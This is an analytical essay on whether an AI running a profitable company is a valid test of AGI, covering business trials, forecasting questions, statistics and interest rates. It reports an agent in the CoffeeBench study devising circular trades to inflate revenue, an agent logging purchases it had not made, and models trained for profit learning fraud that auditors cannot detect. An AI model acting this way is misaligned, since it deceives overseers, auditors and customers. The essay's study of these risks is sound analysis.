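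Finally, such firms could evolve. Patel repeats the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, whom nobody can copy. A firm made of software could copy its staff and culture, and the most profitable versions would spread.

This would be a huge advantage over human firms, but Patel says he is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work. Copying also spreads mistakes. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI manager shared many blind spots, and a firm with 30,000 identical managers could have the same problem on a much larger scale.

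Another difficulty, which Patel himself raises, is that the AIs inside such a firm would know almost everything about it, while its shareholders would know almost nothing. The shareholders may therefore be reluctant to give up their last means of control, even if the AIs would make them richer.

### Whether human-level ability is enough

Patel's firm copies exceptional people, but human-level AI need not be exceptional. A thousand copies of an average manager would still be average managers, although they may be cheap and able to work around the clock. Very few people could build a billion-dollar company, so an AI that can't do it may still be as capable as a typical human. Fridman's test is therefore too hard to be a necessary condition for human-level AGI.

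Patel (2025) argues in a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that the best office workers produce a disproportionate share of the value, while all copies of an AI model are about equally capable at any given time. Comparing a model with the median worker therefore tends to overestimate how much money it can make. An AI could match the median worker and have little effect on business, then have an enormous effect once it matched the best.

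Ordinary founders also fail often. In Lerner's study of venture-backed companies, 18% of first-time founders took their companies public. Suppose an AGI would have the same chance, and a weaker system would have a 2% chance. One failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 / 0.98, or about 0.84, and hardly lowers the probability of AGI. Ten independent failures have a combined ratio of about 0.17 and would lower a 50% probability to about 14%.

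A fairer requirement would be to take over a small, healthy business and keep it profitable for a year. Many people without unusual talent manage this after some training, so an AI that repeatedly failed would lack something those people have.

### Reasons to keep a human in charge

An owner might have a capable AI and still make some decisions, partly because the law in most places generally requires some or all of a company's directors to be human. According to BCG, no country recognised AI systems as legal persons in 2025. BCG expected that, for the foreseeable future, human founders would set the mission of any AI-only firm, sign its documents and take legal responsibility. Such a firm would have no human employees but would still have a human decision-maker.

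Customers might also want someone to hold responsible. BCG imagines an insurer with no staff that charges half the usual premiums and settles claims in minutes. People might still doubt that it would pay after a house fire, and BCG suggests that an established insurer could guarantee the policies. The guarantor would probably demand a say in how the AI firm ran its business.

Competition would do little to remove the last human from a company. Suppose a company costs $10 million a year to run, including $200,000 for a human chair who approves its largest decisions. Dismissing the chair would cut costs by 2%. If the chair prevents one $5 million mistake every ten years, the company avoids a $5 million loss for $2 million in pay. Patel's argument gives owners a strong reason to replace thousands of middle managers, but a much weaker reason to replace the one person who can stop the AI.

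*Looking back from 2041*, a short piece of fiction, imagines a history in which the first fully automated corporations appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. By 2041, AI essentially runs most new companies, but nearly every country still requires human directors, who increasingly let AI do their work. Only a few corporations have no human control even in theory. The scenario is plausible, though not a forecast. In it, someone who looked only at legal control would find almost no fully automated companies, long after AI had taken over management.

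Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the limits of AI, expect humans to keep more than a formal role. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. They think businesses will have strong incentives to supervise AI however capable it becomes, and that regulation can strengthen those incentives. If they are right, AGI could exist for decades in companies that humans still control.

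### Computing costs and physical work

An AI might also be able to run a company but cost too much to use. An AGI that cost $5,000 an hour would still be AGI, but hardly any company would use it. In Bottleneck Labs' September trial, each of the seven agents used about $400 of computing over three days. At that rate, one agent would cost about $48,700 a year, which is more than many small shops could pay a manager.

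High costs are unlikely to last, though. BCG reported in 2025 that the cost of using AI models was falling about tenfold each year. If that continued, the same agent would cost under $5,000 after one year and under $500 after two. The saving would be smaller if owners switched to newer models that did more reasoning.

Even cheap computing has alternative uses. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AGI can do all economically valuable work. The economy eventually automates all the work that growth depends on, but may leave some other work entirely to humans. For example, if an hour of computing could earn $500 designing drugs or $20 running a corner shop, its owner would use it to design drugs. This could explain why a human still ran the shop, but not why the drug company had human managers. Scarce computing power therefore affects where automated companies appear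 first more than whether any appear.

Physical work is a poor explanation for the absence of fully automated companies, because such a company can pay people to do it. BCG expects AI-only firms to start in software, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, which involve little physical work. Patel also doubts that robots will hold back a true AGI for long. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so an AI that learned as well as people do should be able to operate them too.

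### Slow diffusion and firms that start fresh

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is to the word "soon" in the fourth step. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy after the main technical advances. Companies had to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise work, and governments had to adapt the rules. *AI Snake Oil* predicts the same pattern for AI. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models, which has little to do with how fast the technology improves. His slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI will transform the economy "over decades."

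Like Morris and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor object that OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on what society allows as well as on the AI. For example, an AI could not do a medical researcher's whole job unless people let it run large experiments on humans, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people should not allow. A lack of fully automated companies might likewise be weak evidence about what the AI can do.

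Patel calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for models that lack the necessary abilities. He quotes Byrnes, who points out that skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, and argues that AGI could do the same. Patel thinks an AGI would be even easier to take on than a human employee. It could read a company's files and messages in minutes, and an employer that had tested one copy would know what to expect from the next. Firms hire people all the time despite the risk of choosing badly. If AGI were available, he argues, they would spend trillions of dollars a year on it.

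The comparison with immigrants holds for ability, but an immigrant with a work permit can open a bank account, sign a lease and appear in court, none of which an AI can do in its own name. A closer comparison is with skilled immigrants who lack a permit or a recognised qualification and often end up in jobs far below their ability.

A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an automated company can start fresh, with no staff to retrain or old software to replace, so it does not have to wait for existing companies to change. Will Larson, an engineering executive quoted by Willison (2026), says that adopting AI takes knowledge of the business, experience with AI tools and ordinary IT work. In a young company one or two people may cover all three, while a large company needs three departments to cooperate. A company that began with an AI in charge would avoid that problem, although its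 banks, suppliers and customers would still have to get used to it.

The necessity argument also requires only one fully automated company. Slow diffusion explains why most firms have not adopted a technology much better than it explains why none has. In a country with 5 million firms, adoption by one firm in 100,000 would produce 50 examples. Early adopters usually appear long before a technology becomes common, and many people would like to be the first to own a company that ran itself.

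Much of this disagreement is about time. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that slow diffusion adds some years but that a gradual transition "ends up in the same place". *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly says that Narayanan seems to expect a gradual path over the next few decades to systems that can replace humans in much of what they do.

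*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates three events that people often confuse: a capability first exists, organisations deploy it, and society starts to change. The capability probably appears first inside the company that developed it, where outsiders may not see it. One forecaster could therefore expect AGI by 2030 while another expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right. But the paper adds that a sufficiently capable AI might shorten the gaps between these events by helping with its own deployment. An AGI that could write its own training manual, fix its customers' software and apply for its own permits would not need to wait for people to do so.

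### A proof in November and losses in December

In late 2026, AI succeeded at one of the hardest problems in mathematics but failed to run some very small businesses. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

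Ten days after the proof appeared, Andon Labs opened the 15 businesses of MMM-Bench, all of which lost money. Mathematicians had failed for more than 160 years to prove the hypothesis, but millions of people run small businesses at a profit.

The comparison is not quite fair, because Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, while the agents in MMM-Bench had to run their businesses without human help. Claude might also have made money if an experienced shopkeeper had guided it. And Alpöge may have used a stronger version of Claude than the one Andon Labs tested. But the contrast is large enough to need an explanation, and there are two main candidates.

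One possibility is that business requires abilities that AI still lacks. Mathematics gives an AI fixed rules and a reliable check on its work. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. After 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99.99%, and a computer can pick out the valid proof. Starting 10,000 businesses with $1,000 each would cost $10 million, and it might take months to learn which were any good. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* similarly contrasts the tasks that AI agents are improving at, which have clear goals and quick feedback, with the long chains of decisions in CEO-Bench.

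The missing ability may be learning on the job. Patel describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a new training program for every small part of their job. A shopkeeper, for example, has to pick up many small details, such as which supplier is always late and which regular customer wants oat milk. Patel expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn from experience as well as people do.

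Agents in simulated online shops have had trouble of this kind, and banks and identity checks can't explain it. *MerchantBench* found that the agents may gradually stop acting, fail to respond when feedback arrives late, or use their memory in a way that reinforces wrong assumptions.

The Stockholm café is even better evidence, because its AI manager, Mona, dealt with the outside world quite well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered bread too late, which forced the baristas to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson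 of Andon Labs thought Mona forgot its past orders when they no longer fitted into the text it could read at once. By May 2026 the café had spent over three quarters of its budget, though some of that went on setting up.

The other explanation is that the models were capable enough, but access, rules and short trials held them back. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service, and none of the agents could contact strangers. Saul, the agent that ran an iPhone app for Bottleneck Labs, impressed its testers with its engineering and creative thinking, but had only 24 hours to find customers. Faisal notes that the approaching holidays may have skewed demand in MMM-Bench. Three days is also a very short trial, given that Anthropic's shop took months to improve.

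Both explanations are probably partly right. MMM-Bench alone can't distinguish them, because it combined difficult work with tight restrictions and had no human players. The evidence for missing abilities comes mostly from elsewhere, and is stronger for running a business over months than for starting one. Four further trials would help:

| Trial | Likely result if the AI lacks abilities | Likely result if the obstacles are external |
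|---|---|---|
| Experienced founders get the same money, rules and 77 hours | Many make a profit | Most lose money too |
| A human representative completes forms and identity checks but makes no decisions | The AI's results barely change | The AI's results improve a lot |
| The AI runs the same businesses for a year | It repeats mistakes and loses track of its plans | It learns what sells and starts to make a profit |
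| Skilled people play the simulators | They earn much more than the AI | They earn about as much as the AI |

Testers could combine the first two trials to estimate how much each explanation contributes. Suppose human founders make an average of $300, and the AI loses $200 under the same rules. If the AI makes $250 with a representative, then access accounts for $450 of the $500 gap, or 90%. If it still loses $150, access accounts for only 10%, and the rest must have another cause.

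### Able to run a company, but not allowed to

AGI could exist without fully automated companies, because people might not give an AI the power to run a company even if it were able to. A laboratory could build AGI and use it only for research. A government could require human approval for every large payment. Owners could let AI do all the work but make the final decisions themselves.

It is more plausible that if AGI had been cheap, publicly available and legal to put in charge of a company for several years, somebody would probably have done it. Suppose the chance of seeing no fully automated company would be 70% after one such year and 10% after five, and that without AGI there would certainly be none. If we start with a 50% probability that AGI is available on these terms, a year without an automated company lowers it to 41%, and five years lower it to 9%. The absence of such companies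 in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a system released that autumn is not AGI, but it would be much stronger evidence if there were still none by 2031.

The defensible version of the necessity claim is that an AGI should be able to learn to run an ordinary small business about as well as an ordinary adult could, given the same training, money, time and legal rights. This follows fairly directly from Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because an AI that matched a well-educated adult in reasoning, memory and learning would have the abilities the job requires. It does not strictly follow from OpenAI's charter, because an AI could outperform people at most economically valuable work and still be bad at management.

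Failing such a test would count heavily against an AI only if people with the same resources usually passed. None of the real businesses that AI ran in 2025 and 2026 was compared with one run by people with the same resources, so their losses don't rule out AGI. Mona's forgotten orders are more informative than the café's poor sales, because a new café can fail even under a good manager, who would not usually forget what is in the storeroom.

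## Using the test in forecasts: wording, sample size and track record

"An AI runs a company" is too vague to forecast, because two people could agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether an AI was running it. Forecasting websites have to turn the idea into a question with a definite answer, and the wording they choose determines which kinds of success count.

### Questions people have forecast

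Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has a question based on Suleyman's 2023 test. The question, *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024), repeats his instruction and sets a deadline of January 1, 2030.

A stricter version, *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, appeared on Manifold, where people bet with play money. It required net income rather than sales, earned within 12 months. The AI had to be the "final decision-maker", so it could hire a designer but had to approve the design itself or choose how to judge it. The AI's creators could carry out steps that the law reserves for humans. But the evidence required was weaker, since a credible blog post from the company that built the AI could have settled the question.

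Manifold's question *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* set a smaller target and let the AI start with at most $100. It excluded gambling and any other activity in which someone could deploy many agents and wait for one to get lucky. A reply below the question also ruled out theft.

Several questions are about one-person companies. Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025) has a deadline of 2030, while Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* allows ten more years. Manifold's *What will be the first one-person company to reach a $1 billion* describes contractors as the biggest loophole, because a company with one employee could pay 200 freelancers to do the work of staff. A company could meet any of these conditions with a human making every decision, and a fully automated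 company with no people might not count as a one-person company.

The Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) comes closer to full automation in *When will the first company with a market cap above the given*, which requires that an AI chief executive "openly" run the company. A firm that hid its AI manager from customers and regulators would not count.

| Question | Site | Forecast | Date of forecast |
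|---|---|---|---|
| AI turns $100,000 into $1 million before 2030 | Metaculus | 13% | November 2025 |
| AI earns $1 million in net income by August 2026 | Manifold | 15% | April 2025 |
| AI earns over $10,000 from $100 by 2026 | Manifold | 11% | December 2025 |
| Company with one employee is worth $1 billion before 2030 | Metaculus | 6% | November 2025 |
| Billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040 | Manifold | 37% | April 2025 |
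| First $1 billion company openly run by an AI | Metaculus | August 2050 | Autumn 2025 |
| First $1 trillion company openly run by an AI | Metaculus | June 2065 | Autumn 2025 |

All these forecasts are about a year old or older, so they don't reflect GPT-6 Astra or the trials of 2026. Some also come from very few people, such as the dates for an AI chief executive, which had only 18 forecasters. Those dates were also very uncertain. In December 2024, Metaculus showed a median of 2054, with a 25% chance of a date before 2033 and a 25% chance of one after 2087.

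The forecast for Suleyman's test changed little while AI improved. It was 16.3% in October 2024, 17.8% in July 2025 and 13% that November, according to successive versions of the Metaculus page. One reason may be that less time remained. Another is that the outcome also depends on someone giving an AI $100,000, leaving it alone and publishing the result, so a forecaster could think an AI would probably succeed and still give a low probability.

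### A complete example

Forecasters could ask, "Will an AI run at least three of five businesses at a profit for a year, with no human making their decisions?" The question should be void if nobody tries, to separate AI's ability to run businesses from people's interest in trying it.

1. **Attempts.** Before July 1, 2027, an operator publicly names five businesses in different industries, all started by an AI. Only the first operator to do this counts.
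2. **Starting capital.** Each business begins the test with at most $100,000 in cash and stock. It receives no further loans, gifts or investment.
3. **Duration.** The test runs from July 1, 2027 to June 30, 2028. Each business must still be serving customers on the last day.
4. **Profit.** A business passes if it makes at least $20,000 from selling goods or services, after all costs, including model fees at public prices. Trading, gambling and sales to related companies do not count.
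5. **Human work.** People may do physical work and complete formalities that the law reserves for humans. The business pays the market rate for their work.
6. **Interventions.** No human may change, approve, block or repair the AI's decisions, or replace its model, except to stop illegal or dangerous conduct. The operator logs every exception, and the judge deducts any profit that resulted from it.
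7. **Legality.** A business fails if the judge finds that it broke the law to make money.
8. **Judge.** An accounting firm with no stake in the result audits the accounts and the log, and announces the answer by September 30, 2028.

Model fees can make a large difference. They apparently made up most of the loss when Saul ran an iPhone app for Bottleneck Labs. In the seven-model trial that followed, Bottleneck Labs spent about a third more on model fees than the $2,100 in starting money it gave the agents. The example uses public prices because an AI developer could otherwise have its own model run a business without paying these fees.

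The ban on sales to related companies also prevents operators from inflating the result through circular trades. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, six AI agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. When the researchers put GPT-6 Astra under pressure to meet performance targets, it devised circular trades that would inflate revenue or net income. For instance, a roaster could sell beans to a wholesaler for $1,000 and buy them back for the same price. Each would record $1,000 in sales, though no coffee had reached a customer. The trades needed the agreement of the other company's agent, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused them. An operator that controlled both companies could make both sides agree, so an auditor needs to see who the customers are.

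A small business can reach a profit target of $20,000, but so can a gambler. A player with no edge can have an 83% chance of turning $100,000 into $120,000, compared with at most a 10% chance of multiplying the money by ten. The example therefore excludes gambling and requires three successes.

Requiring three successes out of five makes a pass much stronger evidence. Suppose, as before, that an AGI has an 80% chance of succeeding with each business and other systems have a 10% chance. If the results are independent, an AGI would succeed with at least three of the five businesses 94% of the time, and other systems 0.9% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 110, compared with 8 for a single business. A pass would raise a 5% probability of AGI to about 85%.

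The wording of one clause can reverse the answer. Suppose Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that Luna manages, enters as one of the five businesses and makes $20,000, while its human Board behaves as it did in 2026. The shop would fail under clause 6 because the Board approves major strategic decisions. It would pass if clause 6 followed Suleyman's original rule, which lets a human "approve various points". If two of the other businesses had passed, this change would turn the answer to the whole question from no to yes.

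Changing "profit" to "revenue" in a forecast question also changes the answer for Rescheck Desk, the business in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench that sold four building-permit reports but lost money. The business earned revenue in 77 hours but did not make a profit.

### What 15 failures can rule out

None of MMM-Bench's 15 businesses made a profit, but that does not mean the chance of success was zero. If every business had the same chance p of making a profit, independently of the others, the chance that all n of them would fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

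highest success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Businesses, none profitable | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 15 failures together are compatible with a success rate of up to about 18%. Each model ran only five businesses, so its results alone are compatible with a rate of up to about 45%. An investor who could start a business for $1,000 might be very happy with a success rate well below either figure if the successes were large.

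The 18% figure also depends on the businesses being independent, which is doubtful. Three models ran all of them during the same three days, and every sale came through Google ads. If each model's five businesses tended to succeed or fail together, the experiment was closer to three trials than 15. Three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

Adding the seven agents from Bottleneck Labs' September trial would bring the total to 22 failures and lower the limit to 13%. But those agents used other models, had less money and could send unsolicited emails, so there is little reason to think that all 22 had the same chance of success.

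Testing more businesses would give a clearer answer. Giving 59 businesses $1,000 each would cost $59,000, which is very little for a large AI company. But running them for a year would cost about $2.9 million in model fees alone, if the agents used computing at the same rate as in Bottleneck Labs' September trial.

The result would still need a human baseline. If 5% of human founders would be in profit after 77 hours under the same rules, the chance that a group of 15 would all fail to make a profit is 46%. If 20% would be in profit, that chance falls to 3.5%. The 15 losses could therefore be ordinary or very poor, depending on how hard the task is for people.

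### How long new human businesses last

*Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (Van Dyke, 2025) uses official data to report that 79.6% of new businesses in the United States survive one year and 50.6% survive five. The ten-year survival rate is 34.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024).

The human baseline also depends on when and where a business opens. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that one-year survival has ranged from 71.4% for establishments that opened in the South Atlantic states in 2008 to 84.6% for those that opened in the Pacific states in 2021. If 78% of an AI's businesses survived their first year, the AI would outperform the first group but not the second.

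Survival is a much easier standard than profit. In the United Kingdom, the Office for National Statistics' *One-year business survival rate* counts a business as surviving if it has any employment or turnover in the calendar year after the year it started. A business that opened on November 30, 2026 and made one sale in 2027 would count, even if it lost money all year. The American figures cover businesses with employees, so they would leave out MMM-Bench's businesses.

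Three days is too short to compare MMM-Bench's businesses with human ones on either survival or profit. If American businesses closed at a steady rate during their first year, about 0.2% would close in the first 77 hours, so the expected number of closures among 15 businesses is 0.03. All of MMM-Bench's businesses still had money after 77 hours, which matches human businesses on survival, but almost any business would have done the same. Few new businesses would be profitable by then, because they usually pay for a website, stock and advertising before customers arrive.

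After a year, even 15 businesses could give useful evidence. If each had the same 80% chance of survival as American businesses generally, there would be only a 0.4% chance that seven or fewer would survive. Such a poor result would be hard to blame on luck, though the businesses would need to be in similar industries to the human-run ones.

### Predictions that have come due

Suleyman's first prediction was partly right. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, he expected in 2023 that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years, with significant economic effects. By mid-2025 Claude had sold drinks and metal cubes in Anthropic's office. But it had not created the products, people had handled its supplies, the shop had lost money, and the economic effects of AI shopkeepers were negligible.

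Another prediction from this period was clearly wrong. Sifted, a publication about European start-ups, reported in 2024 that Imad Riachi expected the first fully autonomous profitable business in 2025, probably in e-commerce. Riachi had a commercial interest in the idea because he had founded Honu, a London company preparing to sell a system for coordinating AI agents. No such business was publicly known by the end of 2025. A year later, the small online businesses in MMM-Bench were still losing money.

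At Anthropic's Code with Claude conference in 2025, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted with 70% to 80% confidence that a one-person billion-dollar company would appear in about 2026, according to the website Meaning in the Age of AI. By early December 2026 no company had clearly met that description, but two had come fairly close.

One was Medvi, a telehealth company that Matthew Gallagher started from his Los Angeles apartment in September 2024 with $20,000. *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Just Happened*, a reposted article by pramodchandrayan, reports that it had $401 million in revenue and two employees. With two employees, it was not a one-person company, and $401 million is its revenue rather than its value. Investors might well pay more than $1 billion for such a company, but Manifold's question accepts only a valuation from a funding round, a secondary market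 or a share price, so a company that never sold shares could not qualify however much it earned. A telehealth company also needs doctors and pharmacies, and if other firms supply them, the contractor loophole becomes important.

The other was Polsia, the platform whose agents build companies. According to a comment on the Manifold question, Polsia's solo founder, Ben Cera, raised money at a valuation of $250 million. That was below the target, but just one more funding round at four times that valuation would have reached it.

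If no company qualifies by the end of the year, that will be only weak evidence that Amodei forecasts badly, because someone who is 75% sure should be wrong one time in four. But Suleyman, Riachi and Amodei all led AI companies when they made their predictions, and all three seem to have been too optimistic about the timing. Forecasters might reasonably allow extra time for similar predictions from other AI executives.

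Sam Altman avoided this risk in his best-known remark on the subject by giving no date. He told the investor Alexis Ohanian that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear, which he said "now will happen", according to Fortune (2024). James Currier of the venture capital firm NFX said he knew few people who doubted it. Metaculus forecasters later gave it a 6% chance of happening before 2030, which is consistent with Altman's view only if the company appears in 2030 or later. Altman was describing a human founder with AI helpers, rather than an AI chief executive.

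### Predictions still open

Suleyman set a longer deadline at the World Economic Forum in January 2024. He expected AI to be able to market, manufacture and sell a product for profit within five years, and "certainly before the end of the decade" (Mok, 2024, *Google DeepMind cofounder says AI can act like an entrepreneur and inventor*). He also thought it would be cheap and widely available, perhaps as open source. The five years end in January 2029. Current agents can already design a website, take payments and buy advertising, so one could plausibly sell a manufactured product at a profit by then. A test for this prediction would also need to define "cheap".

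In June 2026 Lukas Petersson estimated how many years AI was from replacing people in three kinds of business: zero for vending machines, perhaps two for a company like Walmart, and perhaps five for health care. The last two estimates can be checked in 2028 and 2031.

The estimate of zero years can be checked now, and the evidence is mixed. Before the conference where Petersson gave it, about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent meant to buy supplies for attendees. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo rejected a forged letter on a hotel's letterhead, a clear improvement on the agents that had accepted forged board minutes at The Wall Street Journal. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Running a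 vending machine is usually simpler, so Petersson could still be right about vending machines.

The estimate for Walmart is harder to check because Petersson did not set a pass mark. An AI could take over all of Walmart's ordering by 2028 without setting its strategy, and supporters and critics could both claim to be right.

### An early or a late signal

A one-off business success might come before AGI, because the viral app that Huang imagined needs only one good idea and a lot of luck. A fully automated company that lasts for years might come long after AGI, because it also needs permission from banks, customers and governments, which AI researchers cannot supply.

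Banks are already an obstacle. In October 2026 the broker Charles Schwab blocked Meta's Muse agent from moving customers' money. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, asked, "Something could go wrong and who's liable?" (McKay, 2026, *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents*). He said Schwab was still detecting fewer than 100 such agents a week. Schwab was concerned about agents that use a customer's password. A business account opened for an AI would avoid that problem, but it would still be unclear who is liable when something goes wrong.

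The test itself causes a further delay. In the example question, the operator locks in the model in July 2027 and the judge announces the result up to 15 months later. If models keep improving as quickly as they have on Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, the developer will have replaced the tested model by the time the result is announced.

Automated AI research would probably give an earlier signal than a fully automated company. A laboratory can let an AI run experiments on the laboratory's own computers, without opening a bank account or finding customers, and it has a strong incentive to do so. If this made AI improve much faster, the most important change might happen before any AI had run a company for a year.

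Outsiders may find it harder to observe, however. Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* requires OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind to announce by the end of 2027 that an agent started and managed a training run costing more than $1 million, without human approval of each step. The forecast was 31% in May 2026, but very few people had bet on it. A laboratory could keep such a run secret, whereas an automated company has customers who can be interviewed and accounts that can be audited.

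Tests of ordinary work are another possible early signal. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its general capability index. Such a test takes much less time than running a company. An AI that fails it might still run a vending machine well, but it probably couldn't do all the work of a research organisation.

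### Watching interest rates

The economist Basil Halperin proposes watching real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, while companies that expect fast growth want to borrow and invest. Both push rates up. A standard formula in economics expresses the effect on savers:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth

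Impatience is how much people prefer money now to money later, even if their income stays the same. The number θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Halperin's rule of thumb, that each percentage point of extra growth adds about one point to real interest rates, corresponds to θ = 1. In that case, if impatience is 1% and expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, the real rate rises from 3% to 11%.

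Interest rates depend on what investors expect, so they can move before AGI arrives. They are also very hard for an AI laboratory to manipulate. Halperin considers them a clearer signal than share prices, which can fall even if AI succeeds. For example, competition may keep AI companies' profits low, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's September declaration.

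So far, bond markets have not behaved as if AGI had arrived. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and that Halperin attributes only part of the increase to spending by large technology companies. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin thinks this suggests that the releases disappointed investors. In a survey he helped run, most groups expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth.

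Interest rates, however, measure expected growth rather than AGI. Government borrowing and central banks also affect them, and investors could be wrong about AI. Rates might also rise because people feared a catastrophe, since people who don't expect to survive have little reason to save. And if a developer used an AGI only for research, it might have no visible effect on growth for years.

Interest rates and company tests are most useful together. If rates rose sharply and AI-run companies began to succeed in many industries, each would strengthen the other as evidence of artificial general intelligence. If an AI built a single billion-dollar company while rates stayed flat, the flat rates would suggest that investors saw it as an isolated success.

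### When laboratories train for the test

A well-known company test would become a target for AI laboratories. They could build thousands of simulated shops and train a model in them by rewarding it for profit. The model might then pass the real test without becoming much better at anything else.

Practice after a model's initial training can raise scores quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of computing tasks, compared with 4.6% for GLM-5.2. Both were built on the same base model, and Z.ai credited the improvement to additional training of this kind, according to buildfastwithai's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026). This suggests that a laboratory could raise its score on a business test much faster than it could develop a new base model, though it does not mean that Z.ai trained on the benchmark's questions.

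Suppose such training raised a non-AGI system's chance of passing with each business from 10% to 50%, while an AGI's chance stayed at 80%. The likelihood ratio for one success would fall from 8 to 1.6. The ratio for at least three successes out of five would fall from 110 to 1.9, so that result would raise a 5% probability of AGI to only about 9%. Testing more businesses would help only if the extra ones were in industries the AI had not practised.

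Training a model for profit could also teach it to commit fraud. If a simulated auditor missed circular trades, the model would earn a reward for making them. A laboratory could reduce this risk by penalising fraud, but the model would then learn to avoid only the kinds its trainers could detect.

Some training for the test is legitimate. Pilots who practise in flight simulators become better at flying real aircraft. Similarly, an AI that had practised in 1,000 very different businesses might learn to run almost any business, which is much closer to what the test is meant to detect. Testers could check this by comparing the AI's results in familiar and unfamiliar industries, without changing the model further. If it made a profit in four out of five online shops, which were familiar, but in none of five repair firms, which were not, it had probably learned only how to run online shops. Similar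 results in both groups would suggest a more general ability.

Forecasters need to estimate separately how likely an AI is to pass the test by a given date and how likely it is to be AGI if it passes. Training an AI for the test raises the chance that it passes but lowers the chance that a passing AI is AGI. Someone who expects laboratories to spend heavily on simulated businesses could therefore raise their forecast for Suleyman's test from 13% to 40% without expecting AGI any sooner.
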